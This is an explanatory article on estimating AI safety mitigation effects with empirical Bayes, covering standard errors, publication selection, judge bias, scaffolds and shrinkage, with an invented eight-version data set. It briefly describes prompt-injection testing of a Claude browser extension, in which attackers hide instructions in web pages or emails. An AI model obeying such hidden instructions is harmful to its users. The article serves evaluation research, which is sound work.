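# Estimating the true effects of AI safety mitigations from noisy, selectively published evaluations

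## Why is one published safety result a poor guide to a mitigation's true effect?

A safety mitigation is anything a developer adds to an AI model to make harmful behaviour rarer, such as extra training, an instruction in the system prompt, or a classifier that screens what the model reads. Developers usually judge a mitigation by running the same kind of evaluation with and without it and comparing the rates of unsafe behaviour. The mitigation effect is the percentage-point change in that rate, with reductions counted as positive. For most mitigations, only a handful of these results are public. They come from different model versions (identifiable releases or checkpoints) and from tests of different sizes, and whoever ran the tests chose which results to publish. Empirical Bayes is a family of statistical methods for records of this kind, which use the whole collection of results to correct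 each one.

In an invented example, a developer gives a model 70 hostile prompts and gets 35 unsafe answers, then adds a mitigation, tries 70 new prompts and gets 21 unsafe answers. The unsafe rate has fallen from 50% to 30%, and the developer reports that the mitigation cut unsafe behaviour by 20 percentage points.

Random error is one reason to doubt the 20-point estimate, since a different set of 70 prompts would have given a somewhat different count. The standard error, which is the typical size of this random error, is about 8 points here. The usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) therefore runs from about 4 to about 36 points.

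Real announcements often leave readers to work out the standard error. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, published in August 2025, introduced a browser extension that lets the Claude model click and type on web pages. The company tested it against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or an email, using 123 test cases from 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new mitigations and 11.2% of the time with them, a reduction of 12.4 points. The announcement gave no standard error for this reduction, but it would be a little under 5 points if the testers ran each case once per condition and the cases were independent. (They cannot have done exactly that, since no whole number of successes out of 123 gives 11.2%.) Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about these attacks, called the remaining 11.2% a catastrophic failure rate,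 but a mitigation can have a large effect and still let too many attacks succeed. Reporting rates without standard errors is common. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) covers 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 79% reduce safety to pass/fail rates and treat the observed frequencies as calibrated probabilities.

The other reason is publication selection, meaning that a result's chance of being reported depends on the result itself. Suppose the invented developer announces only statistically significant results, those with a z-score (the estimate divided by its standard error) above 1.96. The reported 20 points passes, with a z-score of 2.5. Now suppose the true effect is 8 points. The signal-to-noise ratio, the true effect divided by the standard error, is then 1, and only about 17% of such evaluations would pass. The developer would announce no estimate under 15.7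 points, and the estimates it did announce would average 20 points. The exaggeration ratio, the size of an estimate divided by the size of the true effect, would average 2.5. Statisticians call this tendency of selected results to overstate the true effect the winner's curse. It can be much worse in weaker studies. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a simulation by Gelman and Carlin of a study with a 6% chance of reaching significance, in which the significant results overstated the true effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them had the wrong sign.

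*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that AI developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively in model cards, the documents that describe a released model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed reporting standard, describes a more specific practice, which is publishing results only for models with the safeguards already switched on. Such a report has no results without the safeguards for comparison, so outsiders cannot calculate a mitigation's effect from it. Neither work measures how often weak results go unpublished. Measuring that would require a registry, a public list of studies entered before their results are known, such as medicine has for drug trials.

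Selection can also occur even when all the results are published, because readers may focus on the largest one. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports tests of language models as judges of safety-relevant answers. One model's accuracy fell by 16.7 points when the description of the expected behaviour was hidden from it. That was the largest of three noisy effects estimated from eighteen test items, and a joint analysis of all three reduced the estimate to 9.7 points, with an interval from -1.8 to 25.7.

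### The two-level model

To correct for any of this, one has to separate real differences between model versions from the noise of the tests. The standard model does so with two levels. Write θᵢ for the mitigation's true effect on version i, yᵢ for the estimate and sᵢ for its standard error. Then:

> θᵢ ~ G
>
> yᵢ | θᵢ ~ N(θᵢ, sᵢ²)

In the upper line, each version has its own true effect θᵢ, drawn from a distribution G, called the effect distribution. In the lower line, an evaluation reports yᵢ, which is the true effect plus normally distributed random error of known typical size sᵢ. Readers see only the yᵢ and sᵢ, not the θᵢ or G. If G were known, it could serve as the prior in an ordinary Bayesian calculation for each version. Empirical Bayes estimates that prior from the collection of results.

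The lower line assumes that the evaluation is right on average. Ganong, Garg and Kasy (2026) point out in *Literature Review and Evidence Aggregation*, a toolkit for economists, that one can also read it as defining θᵢ as the average estimate over endless repetitions of the same study. This reading is safer for AI evaluations. "True effect" then means the effect on that test against that attacker, and if the attacker was weak, pooling more results from the same test will not reveal that weakness.

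When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it retested the extension's original safeguards against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards cut the attack success rate by 3.1 percentage points on Sonnet 4, 3.0 on Sonnet 4.5, 0.9 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.4 on Opus 4.5, whereas the August announcement had reported a cut of 12.4 points for the new mitigations. The attacker was different, so this does not prove the August figure wrong, but that figure was no guide to the later results. An improved set of safeguards did far better, with cuts of 11.8, 11.9, 9.6 and 6.6 points on the same four models. Each rate is based on at least 2,200 or so attempts, so random error is unlikely to explain the gap between 11.9 and 6.6. Part of the reason for the gap is that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded only 8.0% of the time to begin with, so the rate had less room to fall.

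These numbers are now out of date. Anthropic has since reported a success rate below 0.08% in internal tests with Opus 4.8, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. Even a rate of zero supports only a limited claim. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a clean result on a benchmark of feasible size is evidence against harm rates above a level that can be calculated in advance, but no benchmark of feasible size can rule out rates below that level.

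Dividing each estimate by its standard error gives a z-score, which puts all results on one scale and equals the signal-to-noise ratio plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) use this scale in *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (their G is a distribution of signal-to-noise ratios, while G here is a distribution of effects). They used 326,060 z-scores from abstracts in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to reinterpret the result in one further abstract. That abstract reported a hazard ratio of 0.70 for infection with a resistant bacterium, meaning a 30% lower hazard in the treated group, with a z-score of -2.22. Nothing was wrong with the trial, but its result had been selected in the same way as the others. After allowing for the weak results missing from the abstracts, they estimated the signal-to-noise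 ratio to be between -1.49 and -1.39, which corresponds to a hazard ratio of about 0.8. An exact repeat of the trial would reach significance in the same direction only about one time in three.

Chen and colleagues could do this only because they judged the new abstract exchangeable with the others. Exchangeability is the assumption that, before seeing the results, nothing distinguishes one study's true effect from another's. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, stress that this is a judgement of similarity. It does not require the studies to be a random sample from a population, so it can also be made about model versions, which nobody samples at random.

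### Eight invented results

The following data set is invented. It gives results for one mitigation on eight model versions, and the 20-point announcement reappears in it as version C. (Version G is a model version; a plain G always means the effect distribution.)

| Model version | Estimated reduction, points | Standard error | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 12 | 3 | 4.0 |
| version B | 4 | 2 | 2.0 |
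| version C | 20 | 8 | 2.5 |
| version D | 7 | 3 | 2.3 |
| version E | -2 | 5 | -0.4 |
| version F | 15 | 6 | 2.5 |
| version G | 5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| version H | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |

The standard errors range from 2 to 8, so the noise level varies across versions (heteroskedasticity). Version C has the largest reduction and also the largest standard error. Version A gives the strongest evidence that the mitigation has any effect, with an estimate four standard errors from zero. Unsafe behaviour rose slightly in the test on version E. Seven of the eight z-scores exceed 1.96, several of them narrowly. This could mean that other results went unpublished, but the table is not enough to tell.

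### Three things a reader might want to know

A regulator deciding whether to recommend the mitigation in general may want its average effect, the mean of G. The plain average of the eight estimates is 8.75 points, but it gives version C's noisy 20 the same weight as version B's much more precise 4. If the mitigation had the same effect on every version, the best average would weight each result by one over its squared standard error, giving 6.4. If the true effects differ, the right weights are more even, so even estimating the mean requires an estimate of how spread out G is.

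An average can also hide how much an effect varies from study to study. Higgins and colleagues compare eight real trials of albumin in critically ill patients, which show no detectable variation in the effect, with 80 made-up studies whose effects vary widely. The standard analysis gives the same mean and the same standard error for both data sets.

The developer about to release version C needs to know what the mitigation does on that version. The answer lies between the average, which leaves out the evidence specific to version C, and the raw result of 20, which leaves out the seven other results. Shrinkage pulls noisy estimates towards a common value and moves noisier estimates further, so version C's 20 would move a long way and version B's 4 would hardly move. Ganong and colleagues remark that many meta-studies describe the distribution of effects but don't estimate the effects in individual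 studies, though a decision about one particular site requires those estimates.

The idea that a test on version A should change the estimate for version C dates from the 1950s. Robbins showed in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics* (1956) that when a problem recurs many times with the same unknown prior, past observations can stand in for knowledge of that prior. James and Stein proved in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961) that with three or more normal means to estimate, a shrinkage rule has a smaller expected total squared error than taking each result at face value, whatever the true means are. In *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shrinking 18 baseball players' early-season batting averages removed 72% of the total squared error in predicting the rest of the season.

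That guarantee covers the total, not each member of the group. Efron (2019), in *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes*, notes that an insurer could sensibly pool traffic accidents with flood claims if it only wanted to lower its average error across its whole business. Pooling them would be a bad idea if the insurer wanted to estimate one flood claim. The developer of version C also needs an estimate for a single case, and so has to care which other versions are in the pool.

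Someone else may ask on what share of versions the mitigation achieves less than 5 points, whether it makes some versions worse, or what to expect on the next release. These questions are about G, the whole distribution of effects. A histogram of the published estimates is wider than G because it includes noise as well as the real differences between versions. The variance of the eight invented estimates is about 47, and their average squared standard error is about 21, so a good part of the spread is probably noise.

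Shrinking every estimate and redrawing the histogram makes it too narrow. *Posterior Average Effects* (2019) gives the algebra for studies of equal precision. Let ρ be the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance. In a large collection, the variance of the raw estimates is 1/ρ times the variance of the true effects, and the variance of the shrunken estimates is ρ times it. If true effects had a standard deviation of 4 points and every study had a standard error of 4, the raw estimates would have a standard deviation of 5.7 and the shrunken ones 2.8. Each shrunken estimate would still be a better guess than the raw one at the true effect of its own version.

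Estimating G, the distribution of true effects, therefore requires its own calculation, deconvolution, which removes the known noise from the distribution of estimates. Robbins listed this as a separate problem in his 1956 paper and wrote that it still awaited a satisfactory solution. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes a compromise for people who want one set of numbers for every purpose, the "triple-goal" estimates of Shen and Louis. These fit the overall distribution, estimate the ranking separately, and then assign values from the fitted distribution in rank order. They depend heavily on a good prior, which eight results can hardly supply.

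## How noisy is a single safety-evaluation result?

The two-level model assumes each standard error sᵢ is known. In practice, an evaluator has to calculate it, and the usual formula covers only some of the ways a test result can be wrong.

That formula treats the test items as a random sample. Suppose an evaluator runs a model once on each of 80 hostile prompts and gets 20 unsafe answers, a failure rate p of 25%. If the runs are independent, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in 80 tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the rate is then

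> SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.25 × 0.75/80) = 0.048

or 4.8 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 15.5% to 34.5%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts.

A mitigation effect is the difference between two failure rates, so it has the errors of both. For the invented version C, the 50% rate has a standard error of 6.0 points and the 30% rate has one of 5.5. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, 8.1 points, which appears in the table as "about 8". To reduce this to version B's 2 points at the same failure rates, the developer would need about 1,150 prompts in each condition.

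### Repeated runs and reused prompts

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and a harmful answer in the next. Evaluators often set the temperature, the parameter that controls this randomness, to zero, but some variation remains. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions to hosted models more than once at temperature zero. On Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests where a trained classifier scores the responses, the median model's score changed on 2.8% of items. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it changed on 25%. Much of the TruthfulQA figure is probably due to the scorer, which measures how similar an answer is to reference answers, so a small rewording can push an answer across the scoring threshold.

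When the evaluator runs each prompt once, the binomial formula already includes this randomness. It goes wrong when the 80 runs are really 20 prompts run four times each, because runs on the same prompt tend to come out alike. The clustered standard error allows for that. With m runs per prompt and a correlation r between two runs on the same prompt, it is

> clustered SE = SE × √(1 + (m − 1)r)

Self-disagreement rates give an idea of r. At an overall failure rate of 25%, disagreement on 2.8% of items implies an r of about 0.93, and the standard error of the 80 runs rises from 4.8 to 9.4 points. Running the 20 prompts once each would have given 9.7, so the other 60 runs barely reduced the error. If runs disagree on 25% of items, r is about 0.33 and the standard error is 6.8. Repeats help more in that case, though 80 different prompts would still be better.

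Prompts can also be clustered without being identical. In Anthropic's browser test, for example, cases from the same attack scenario probably succeed or fail together.

Reusing prompts helps when the evaluator uses the same ones with and without the mitigation. Hard prompts then count equally on both sides, and only the prompts on which the outcome changed contribute to the difference. If b prompts went from unsafe to safe and c went the other way, out of n, the paired standard error is

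> paired SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose the developer of version C had kept the same 70 prompts, and 17 had become safe while 3 had become unsafe. The effect would still be 20 points, but its standard error would be 5.9 instead of 8.1. This smaller standard error can't be calculated from the two failure rates alone.

If the mitigation is a form of extra training, the training adds randomness too. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Signal and Noise*, using 30 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and code, none of them safety tests. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on one science benchmark varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 checkpoints of training. They also trained 20 such models that differed only in their random starting values or in the order of the training data. Scores differed most between these models on the benchmarks where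 they also varied most between checkpoints, so variation between checkpoints can be used to estimate the noise from training without training many models.

Their "signal-to-noise ratio" for a benchmark is the spread of scores between models divided by the fluctuation between checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio explained about 63% of the variation in how reliably a ranking of small models predicted the ranking of larger ones. Neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted much alone. A standard error calculated from test items leaves out training noise. A developer releasing one particular checkpoint can ignore that noise, but anyone estimating the training method's general effect has to count it as error.

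### Rates near 0% and 100%

If none of the 80 runs fails, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model never fails. Yet a model with a true failure rate of 3.7% would produce 80 clean runs one time in twenty. With one failure in 80, the formula gives a 95% interval from -1.2% to 3.7%, although a failure rate can't be negative. These errors matter a lot for safety tests because good mitigations push failure rates towards zero.

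Pooling gives more weight to results with smaller standard errors. When the failure rate is near zero, a run that has few failures by luck also has a smaller calculated standard error, so it gets too much weight in the pooled estimate.

The remedy is to model the failure counts directly. The lower line of the two-level model becomes two binomial distributions, one for failures without the mitigation and one for failures with it, and the true effect is the difference between their underlying rates. For a single rate, *Don't Pass@k* (2025) proposes a Bayesian calculation with a simple closed form. With a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely, 80 runs without a failure give an estimated failure rate of 1.2% and a 95% upper bound of 3.6%.

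The same work recommends declaring a difference only when two intervals don't overlap. This rule is stricter than testing the difference directly. For example, the intervals for version C's two rates overlap slightly, at around 40%, although the difference between the rates is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

A cruder fix is to move extreme rates inwards by hand. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six reference models ten times on each of 50 questions and used a binomial model to place new models among them. To avoid dividing by zero, they replaced observed rates of 0% and 100% with 1% and 99%. But ten failures in a row are weak evidence for a success rate as low as 1%, because a model that succeeded 26% of the time would also fail all ten runs about one time in twenty.

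### The judge that scores the answers

Another language model now usually judges whether open-ended answers are unsafe. Suppose the judge catches 90% of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If a mitigation reduces the true rate of unsafe answers from 50% to 30%, the measured rate falls from 50% to 34%, so the measured effect is a fifth smaller than the true one. Testing more prompts does not correct this bias.

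A judge's errors can also make a mitigation appear to reduce failures when it doesn't. Suppose a mitigation only makes safe answers sound more cautious, and the judge now wrongly flags 5% of them instead of 10%. If the true failure rate stays at 50%, the measured rate will fall by 2.5 points.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on raw judge scores as the status quo in AI evaluation. Its software supports prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of trusted labels, usually human ones, to estimate and correct the judge's average error.

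The choice of scorer can change a study's conclusions, as Gringras (2026) found in *Safety Under Scaffolding*. An early version detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, a method that agreed poorly with the language-model judge that replaced it. Over 11,622 answers, their Cohen's kappa was 0.35, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrase searching would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. In a side experiment, a scoring program misread the word "I" at the start of long answers as a multiple-choice letter. This produced a 48-point gap between two software frameworks, which fell to 15 points once Gringras fixed the bug. Gringras found the bug by reading the raw answers; statistical robustness checks had missed it.

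### Format and scaffolding

Gringras's study mainly tested whether safety scores still hold when a model runs inside a scaffold, the software that feeds it prompts and handles its output. He preregistered the main experiment, filing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. It covered six models available in February 2026 and four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA for misconceptions, and a third benchmark for sycophancy (agreeing with the user's opinions). The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to check whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

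Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason and call simple tools in a loop. The multi-agent scaffold adds a critic that reviews the first answer. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the results. After exclusions, 60,112 scored evaluations remained.

ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the pooled safety rate by 0.8 points, within the 2-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 8.1. He calculated the intervals by resampling the 2,617 test cases, keeping all the answers to each case together because every scaffold faced the same cases. For ReAct, this gave an interval from a drop of 1.2 points to a drop of 0.2. Treating the answers as independent would have given an interval from a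 drop of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.2, which includes zero.

Much of the map-reduce loss may come from how the scaffold changes the question. Most test items were multiple-choice, and map-reduce usually dropped the answer options before passing on the parts. In a smaller test, Gringras put the options back, and four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their loss. The fifth, Llama 4, recovered nothing.

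This led him to a separate experiment on format, with 4,400 records from five models. He fixed its design before collecting the data but did not preregister it. The models answered the same items in multiple-choice and open-ended form:

| Benchmark | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
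| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | -9.2 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | -1.0 |

Switching between multiple-choice and open-ended questions shifted the measured rate by about 5 to 20 points on the three safety benchmarks. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so the shift combines the effects of format and scoring. It also differed by model. On sycophancy, it was 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 and 32.9 for Opus 4.6, so GPT-5.2 ranked first in one format and Opus 4.6 in the other.

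These are systematic differences of method, and more test items do not reduce them. With 8,000 independent prompts instead of 80, the standard error of a 25% failure rate would fall from 4.8 points to about 0.5, but a gap of 5 points between formats would remain. Some of this cancels in a mitigation effect, provided the evaluator uses the same format, scaffold and judge with and without the mitigation. It cancels fully only if the method shifts both rates equally, and shifts as uneven as those on sycophancy make that hard to assume. (A developer can also try several configurations and report the best.)

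In Gringras's main experiment, the benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in individual safe-or-unsafe outcomes and the scaffold explained 0.5%. Another 77.6% was variation between answers within the same combination of model, scaffold and benchmark. The benchmark's share is large partly because the four tests define safety differently. Under direct prompting, models gave the safe answer 90.8% of the time on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy. Scaffolds explained little of the variation partly because opposite effects cancel, and the 0.5% therefore understates how much a scaffold can change a particular model's score. On the sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

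Gringras also estimated how reliable a single combined safety score would be. The coefficient he used is 1 if differences between models' average scores would persist under other benchmarks and scaffolds, and 0 if they reflect only the benchmarks and scaffolds chosen. His estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interval covers most of the possible range, as expected with complete data for only five models. Leaving out the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58. This is a good reason not to base a release decision on a combined score from these four tests, but it doesn't show that such scores are worthless.

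Gringras himself reports most of the study's weaknesses. Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 from the results reduces the map-reduce loss from 7.3 points to 5.6. Gringras also replaced the registered statistical model with a simpler one.

### Modelling the layers

Evaluation data usually come in layers, with repeated runs within items, items within topics and topics within benchmarks. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a framework from the British government's AI Security Institute, models the layers together instead of averaging them away first. In a simple version, the number of failures on an item is binomial with that item's own failure probability p, and

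> log(p/(1 − p)) = overall level + topic effect + item effect

The left side can take any value while p stays between 0 and 1, so the model cannot predict a negative failure rate. The topic effects come from one distribution and the item effects from another, and the model estimates the width of each from the data. The estimate for an item with few runs relies partly on data from the other items, much as the estimates for model versions do in the two-level model.

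UK AISI tried this on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for AI agents. A model solved many of the tasks either every time or never. A beta-binomial model, which lets the success probability vary, fitted better than a plain binomial. It allows for the same extra variance as the clustered formula. In a comparison of two models, however, the framework gave differences similar to those from ordinary t-tests, with a fuller account of their uncertainty.

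*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) combines this kind of model with pairing to check whether stopping a test early changes its result. It matches scores from the short and full runs item by item, then pools the differences from several tests in a hierarchical model.

Such a model can estimate how much variation a source adds only if that source varies in the data. If one judge scored every answer, we can't tell from the scores how another judge would have scored them.

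The items themselves are the subject of the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, two of whom work at UK AISI. They gave eight safety benchmarks, with 5,255 items, to 192 models and applied item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In their model, the probability that a model with ability t gives the desired answer to an item is

> P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

where b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates stronger from weaker models. An item that nearly every model passes says little about any of them. By choosing each next item to suit the model under test, the researchers estimated scores on three of the benchmarks from about ten items, with 18–34% less error than ten random items gave. The advantage faded as tests grew longer, and with 50 items random choice did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

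They also found that the benchmarks measure several underlying abilities rather than one. A single ability explained 47% of the variation in models' benchmark abilities, while three explained 77%. The three were strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm in context, though the evidence for the third is weaker. Models that did well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. A mitigation that only makes a model refuse more could therefore have a positive effect on one safety benchmark and a negative effect on another. Pooling results from both would show a wide spread of effects even for a single model version.

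### Errors that results share

The two-level model also assumes that the random errors in different results are unrelated. That is doubtful when one developer tests eight model versions with the same prompts and the same judge. If the mitigation happens to work unusually well on those prompts, all eight estimates will be too high.

Suppose the errors in the eight invented results have a pairwise correlation of 0.3, and the true effect is the same on every version. If the analysis treats the errors as independent, the precision-weighted average of 6.4 points has a standard error of 1.1 and an interval from 4.3 to 8.5. Allowing for the correlation raises the standard error to 1.8 and widens the interval to 3.0 to 9.9. Each additional version tested in the same way would improve precision by less, because averaging does not remove the shared part of the error. Errors are also correlated when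 a developer compares several mitigations with the same unmitigated run. If the runs are of equal size and have similar failure rates, the shared baseline alone produces a correlation of about 0.5.

Shared errors also distort the estimated spread of true effects. An error that moves all the estimates together doesn't add to their spread, so subtracting the full noise variance removes too much and makes the estimated distribution of true effects too narrow. Other patterns of correlation can make it too wide.

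Both happened in simulations by Sun and Stephens (2018), in *Solving the Empirical Bayes Normal Means Problem with Correlated Noise*. They took data on gene activity in 119 human livers, drew two random groups of five samples and compared the activity of 10,000 genes. The groups were random, so there were no true differences, and independent z-scores would have had a standard deviation very close to 1. But the activity of different genes is correlated, and the z-scores were too spread out in some draws and too bunched in others. Sun and Stephens then added true effects with a known distribution and ran four empirical-Bayes programs that assume independence. All four did reasonably well when the noise was independent. With correlated noise, they overestimated the spread of true effects in draws where the noise was too spread out and underestimated it in draws where the noise was too bunched.

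How widespread the correlations are matters more than how strong they are. If 10,000 results came in 5,000 identical pairs, the histogram would look almost normal, but a weak influence shared by every result, such as a common judge or set of prompts, can distort it badly. Sun and Stephens wrote a program that uses the histogram's shape to separate correlated noise from true effects, but it needs many results, and eight would not be enough.

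An evaluator who has the item-by-item answers can account for shared prompts by resampling the prompts and recalculating all eight effects each time, much as Gringras did with his test cases. Readers who see only a published table of effects and standard errors cannot do this. Resampling would not reveal an error that the judge makes on every prompt.

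## How does shrinkage combine many noisy results?

Suppose that the errors in the eight invented results are independent and that the standard errors are right. Shrinkage then needs one more assumption, a shape for G, the distribution of true effects. The simplest choice is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation t. (If G is lopsided or has several peaks, it needs other methods.)

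There are now two pieces of information about a version's true effect θᵢ. Its own evaluation gives the estimate yᵢ, with variance sᵢ². The other versions suggest a value near m, with variance t². Bayes' theorem multiplies the two normal curves:

> density of θᵢ given yᵢ ∝ exp(−(θᵢ − m)²/2t²) × exp(−(yᵢ − θᵢ)²/2sᵢ²)

The product is another normal curve. Its mean is an average of m and yᵢ, each weighted by one over its variance, and this rearranges into the normal-normal rule:

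> posterior mean = m + [t²/(t² + sᵢ²)](yᵢ − m)
>
> posterior variance = t²sᵢ²/(t² + sᵢ²)

Shrinkage multiplies each estimate's distance from the mean by the fraction in square brackets. The fraction is one half when the evaluation's standard error equals t.

### Estimating m and t

Nobody knows m or t in advance, so empirical Bayes estimates them from the same eight results. The usual method in medicine is that of DerSimonian and Laird, which many statistics programs use by default, according to Veroniki, Jackson and colleagues (2015), in *Methods to estimate the between‐study variance and its uncertainty in meta‐analysis*. It starts from the precision-weighted average, or fixed-effect mean, with weights wᵢ = 1/sᵢ²:

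> Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ = 5.573 / 0.868 = 6.42

The next step measures how far the results scatter around this mean, relative to their noise:

> Q = Σwᵢ(yᵢ − 6.42)² = 13.64

If all the true effects were equal, Q would average one less than the number of results, which is 7 here. Real differences between versions raise that average by t² times a known quantity, Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ, which is 0.688 for these standard errors. Setting the observed Q equal to its expected value gives

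> t² = (13.64 − 7) / 0.688 = 9.65

so t is about 3.1 points. (When Q is below 7, the method sets t to zero.) The last step recalculates the mean with weights 1/(sᵢ² + t²), which gives the random-effects mean of 7.20. It is higher than 6.42 because versions B and G, which have small effects and small standard errors, now carry 41% of the weight instead of 58%.

This is a method of moments because it matches a calculated average to an observed one. *Approximate confidence intervals for moment‐based estimators of the between‐study variance* points out that it doesn't require the true effects to be normally distributed. Maximum likelihood assumes that they are, so each estimate yᵢ should follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance t² + sᵢ². A computer searches for the m and t that make the eight observed results most probable. This gives m = 6.9 and t² = 3.9, which is less than half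 the method-of-moments estimate of t².

### The eight results after shrinkage

With the DerSimonian–Laird values, m = 7.20 and t² = 9.65, the rule gives:

| Model version | Raw estimate | Standard error | Share of distance kept | Shrunken estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| version A | 12 | 3 | 52% | 9.7 |
| version B | 4 | 2 | 71% | 4.9 |
| version C | 20 | 8 | 13% | 8.9 |
| version D | 7 | 3 | 52% | 7.1 |
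| version E | -2 | 5 | 28% | 4.6 |
| version F | 15 | 6 | 21% | 8.9 |
| version G | 5 | 2 | 71% | 5.6 |
| version H | 9 | 4 | 38% | 7.9 |

For version C, the shrunken estimate is 7.20 + 0.131 × (20 − 7.20) = 8.9 points, less than half the 20 points the developer announced. C had a higher raw estimate than A but now ranks below it, because shrinkage keeps only 13% of C's 12.8-point distance above the mean (1.7 points) and 52% of A's 4.8-point distance (2.5 points). If versions typically differ by about 3 points, a true effect of 20 would be extraordinary, but an error of 12 points would be unremarkable in a test with a standard error of 8.

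Shrinkage can change the ranking of results only when their standard errors differ. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) gives an example from blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest raw rate was 29% above what its age structure predicted, with a standard error of 30 points, and shrinkage cut this to 3.5%. The next-highest city was 21% above, with a standard error of only 4 points, so its estimate fell only to 19% and it ranked far ahead of the first city.

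A still has only about a 59% chance of a larger true effect than C, even if m and t are exactly right. The estimated reduction of 4.6 points for version E is also doubtful, because it comes entirely from the results on other versions. E's own test found slightly more unsafe behaviour with the mitigation.

### What the James–Stein theorem guarantees

The shrunken estimates above depend on a model of how true effects vary. The guarantee that James and Stein proved needs no such model, but it does require k independent estimates with normal errors and the same known standard error s, where k is at least three. Choose any guess c, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (yᵢ − c)². Their rule replaces each estimate with

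> c + (1 − (k − 2)s²/S)(yᵢ − c)

The k raw estimates have an expected total squared error of ks². If the guess is exactly right for every member, the James–Stein estimates have an expected total of only 2s², however large k is. Their advantage shrinks as the true effects move away from the guess, but their expected total never exceeds ks². With only one or two estimates, any rule that has a lower expected total than the raw estimates for some true effects must have a higher one for others.

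The formula is the normal-normal rule with t estimated from the data. If the true effects come from a normal distribution centred on c, then (k − 2)s²/S equals, on average, s²/(t² + s²), the share of each result's distance from c that the rule removes. Efron and Morris shrink towards the average of the results instead of a guessed c. This changes k − 2 to k − 3, so their method needs at least four results.

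The guarantee covers only the total error, so shrinkage can make the estimate for a single member worse. Efron and Morris calculate that, in a collection of k members, one member's expected squared error can be up to about k/4 times that of its raw estimate, or roughly double when k is eight. In the baseball example, shrinkage gave worse predictions for three of the 18 players. One was Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group. He batted .400 early on and .346 for the rest of the season. His shrunken estimate was .290, which was slightly further off than his raw average.

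The guarantee is also about averages over many repetitions. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) simulated 100 million draws with three means, all truly zero, and found that the James–Stein rule does not make losses of every size less likely. When all the raw estimates fall very close to the guess, S is tiny, and the formula moves the estimates far past the guess to the other side. Setting the multiplier to zero whenever it would be negative prevents this, and that version appeared to reduce the chance of losses of every size.

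The eight invented results have unequal standard errors, so the formula does not apply to them as it stands. The case for the shrunken estimates in the table depends instead on the two-level model. If that model is right and t is 3.1, the raw estimates have an expected total squared error of 167, the sum of the squared standard errors. Shrinkage towards an estimated mean reduces this to about 52, before allowing for error in t. Versions C and F account for about 70% of the reduction, while the estimates for B and G improve very little.

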